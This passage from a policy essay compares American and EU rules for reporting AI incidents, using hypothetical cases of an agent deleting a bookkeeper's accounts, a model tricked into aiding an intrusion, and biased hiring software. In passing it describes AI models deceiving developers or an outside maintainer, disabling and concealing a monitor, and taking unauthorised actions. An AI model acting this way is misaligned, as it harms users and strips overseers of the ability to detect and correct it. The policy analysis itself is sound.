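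| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Nobody reports, because bookkeeping is not a high-risk use | Nobody reports, because a general assistant is not a high-risk system | The recruitment system's provider, within 15 days |

None of the three cases is reportable in either American state. The deletion and the rejections injured nobody, and the losses in the first two cases are tiny fractions of $1 billion. Legislators deliberately chose these thresholds to learn about catastrophes, but as a result the two laws will produce almost no information about the failures that users encounter most often.

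Larger losses would not always make an incident reportable. Suppose the intruder had used the model to disable a payment network, causing $1.2 billion of damage. If he directed the model step by step, the developer could leave the attack out of its reports because a human supervised it, but if he gave the agent a goal and left it to run unsupervised, the attack would probably qualify. The model's engineers would want to study both cases because the same lie about permission worked on the model in each.

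The bookkeeper's case is the most likely to go unrecorded under every rule. She approved the command, she probably blames herself, and it is unclear whether lost accounts count as "serious harm to property." No law requires the developer to find out why the agent proposed the deletion. If another company built the agent on a frontier model, that company may hold the best logs, but it has no duty in California or New York because it did not train the model.

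Article 73 works best in the case of the faulty settings. Although the employer made the mistake, it must tell the system's provider about the incident, and the provider must report and investigate it. The provider might then find both a confusing setting and a model that scored women lower. An employer investigating alone might have corrected the setting and stopped there.

SB 53 probably would not have covered the attack on an open-source project during the AI Security Institute's test either. Nobody was hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion. Without such harm, the law applies only if a model deceives its developer, and Mythos 5 deceived an outside maintainer.

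### Duties that begin when the developer knows

California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. The law does not specify whether a strong suspicion counts as discovery. New York's deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has, so a company there cannot wait for its final conclusion.

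Suppose an engineer sees a log on 1 March suggesting that a model has disabled one of the company's monitors and hidden the change. Her team confirms it on 20 March. In New York, the report might be due on 4 March. In California, it would be due on 16 March if the engineer's observation counts as the discovery, or 4 April if the company may count from the confirmation.

Neither state requires developers to look for the incidents they must report. This matters less for a disaster with 50 deaths, which the government would hear about anyway. It matters most when a model deceives its developer, because outsiders have almost no way to find out. Reports of such deception are the most informative ones the American laws require, but developers can also avoid having to make them most easily, by not looking for it.

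The fines may add little incentive to report incidents. California can fine large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of their revenue. Suppose reporting an incident would add $5 million to a company's expected costs from lawsuits and lost customers, and the state has a one in five chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected fine for not reporting is then at most $200,000. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeated violations would raise it to $600,000. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but the penalty clauses in both states cover only large ones.

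Employees could make discovery more likely. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents if they tell the authorities that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection is useful when someone has seen a log of the model's actions, but not if the company never kept one. An employee who believes a user caused an incident may also see nothing to disclose.

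The EU Code requires more active tracking. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must monitor sources such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and downstream companies clear ways to report problems. act legal argues that tracking has to begin before an incident. A developer with two days to describe a chain of events has little time to start designing its records after the harm.

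There is no public evidence yet on how well any of these duties work. California's office is to publish annual summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company reported a particular incident.

### Why a harmful output is harder to report than a crash

Developers have good reasons to resist a rule as broad as the crash reporting order. A crash happens at one time and place, and a sensor can detect the impact. But the same model answer about drug doses may help a nurse and injure a teenager. The harm can take months to appear, and the developer may never learn what the user did with the answer.

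The number of possible incidents is another difficulty. Suppose a hypothetical company's agents complete 100 million tasks a day and take a seriously unauthorised action in 100 of them. If its detector caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless tasks, staff would receive about 10,090 alerts a day, and fewer than 1 percent would be correct. If the law required a report for every alert, the regulator would receive more reports in a day than NHTSA expects in a year.

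Investigating alerts also means reading what users wrote. Chatbot conversations can contain medical details, legal problems and business secrets, and people may write more freely if the company deletes the conversations soon. Some customers buy a service because the developer stores nothing. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot observe most of the model's use.

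Reports can create security risks because a clear account of how a user tricked a model into helping with an intrusion also shows other intruders how to do the same. SB 53 therefore exempts reports from public records requests and restricts access to assessments of models that a company uses internally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would help a small state that receives few reports, but any system that holds reports of failures in every leading model would be an attractive target for attackers.

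Causation is also often unclear. The man who broke into the logistics company may have used two AI models, a published guide and a stolen password. Each model's developer could truthfully say that he might have succeeded without its product. A car maker can dispute why its vehicle stopped, but there is rarely any doubt that the vehicle was involved.

These objections are strongest for chatbots that only give advice. Agents are closer to vehicles, because their actions happen at a definite time and leave records in other systems. The bookkeeper's agent ran a specific command in a specific folder, and a developer can log that command without storing everything she wrote to the agent. A regulator can also define an unauthorised deletion more easily than a harmful conversation.

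### Choosing what triggers a report

Event triggers therefore suit agents better than chatbots. A rule could list events such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, deleting data outside its assigned folder, sending private files to an unapproved recipient or switching off a monitor. Developers would report these whether or not the user had been careless. Any list is limited, though, to the kinds of failure people already know about. The bookkeeper's accounts were inside the assigned folder, so this list would have missed their deletion unless it also included large deletions that the user tried to reverse.

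Reporting triggered by a claim is still useful when an AI's advice causes harm. A conversation in which a model recommended a dangerous dose may look normal in the logs, and a complaint may be the first sign that it caused harm. Some complaints will be mistaken or dishonest, and people who blame themselves will not complain. NHTSA's order partly addresses this by covering both actual and alleged contributions to a crash, and an AI rule could do the same for serious injuries.

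Near misses would provide more data than either, usually before anyone is hurt. New York's original text shows that legislators can write a reporting trigger for near misses, though they readily gave it up in the amendment. Developers would object to the volume of reports and to looking worse than rivals that search less for near misses. A regulator could reduce both problems by collecting confidential monthly counts and full details of only a random sample.

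Random sampling can miss rare flaws. If a company submits 50 randomly chosen events, the sample will almost certainly include a flaw that causes one event in ten, but it will miss a flaw that causes one in a hundred about 60 percent of the time. The company would therefore still need to report the most serious near misses individually.

These triggers work only if the developer can detect the event. The economic models predict an advantage to not looking, and NHTSA's reliance on notice leaves that advantage in place. A duty to be able to detect incidents would remove it. For agents, the duty could require developers to record the commands agents ran, the permissions they had and the approvals they received, and to keep those records for at least, say, six months. That would have preserved the bookkeeper's log even if she had taken ten weeks to notice the loss.

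The privacy objection still applies, because a list of commands can reveal a client's name or an unannounced merger. Customers with sensitive work could keep the log on their own computers and release it only after an incident. But then the developer could not search all its customers' logs for the same fault, and a customer who expected blame might withhold theirs. A detection duty also costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one, so a legislator might limit it to agents that can move money, delete data or control equipment.

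### Making a full report less costly

The Commission's template states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This has no downside for the public and may reassure a developer that wants to report while the facts are still uncertain. A provision with a similar purpose in New York's law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. A company can therefore report that its model was deceived and still argue in court that the intruder was at fault.

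Neither statement keeps the report itself out of a lawsuit. Exemption from public records laws stops a journalist from obtaining the state's copy but does not by itself stop a claimant from demanding the developer's. The breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed worried about what a written analysis would contain, and a disclaimer on the first page would not remove that concern. The European Commission says incident reporting is meant both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability, but a company that fears being held accountable may write down less of the information that would help detect risks.

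Legislators could adopt the approach that Schwarcz and colleagues propose for data breaches and protect a developer's analysis, but not its logs, from use in court. New York's office can require information about what happened after a critical safety incident, so it could test part of this idea without a new law by asking for a root cause analysis, as the EU Code does. But its rulemaking power does not clearly let it keep that analysis out of court.

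As with data breaches, a small claimant like the bookkeeper would struggle to interpret the logs without help. A company might also label ordinary records as analysis to keep them secret. Any such law would have to specify which records stay available and let a judge or regulator check compliance.

A fund or compulsory insurance could pay people for certain losses without asking who was at fault, much as British insurers must pay first when an automated car causes an injury while driving itself. The bookkeeper would not have to prove that the agent was defective, and the developer would have less reason to emphasise her approval of its proposal. Investigators could then study the proposal and the approval together.

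How developers pay for such a scheme would affect what they investigate. If ten companies split the cost equally, each bears only a tenth of the losses its agents cause, so a study that prevents $500,000 of claims saves the company that pays for it only $50,000. Premiums based on each company's record would restore the incentive to investigate, but they would also give companies a reason to dispute or discourage claims. A scheme might also reduce the number of lawsuits, making it less likely that a lawyer finds a log the company said it did not have.

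Legislators would also have to decide which losses qualify. Data destroyed by an agent would be a manageable starting point, because the log records what the agent deleted and an invoice records the cost of restoring it. Compensating people injured by harmful advice would reopen the argument over whether the model or something else in the person's life caused the injury.
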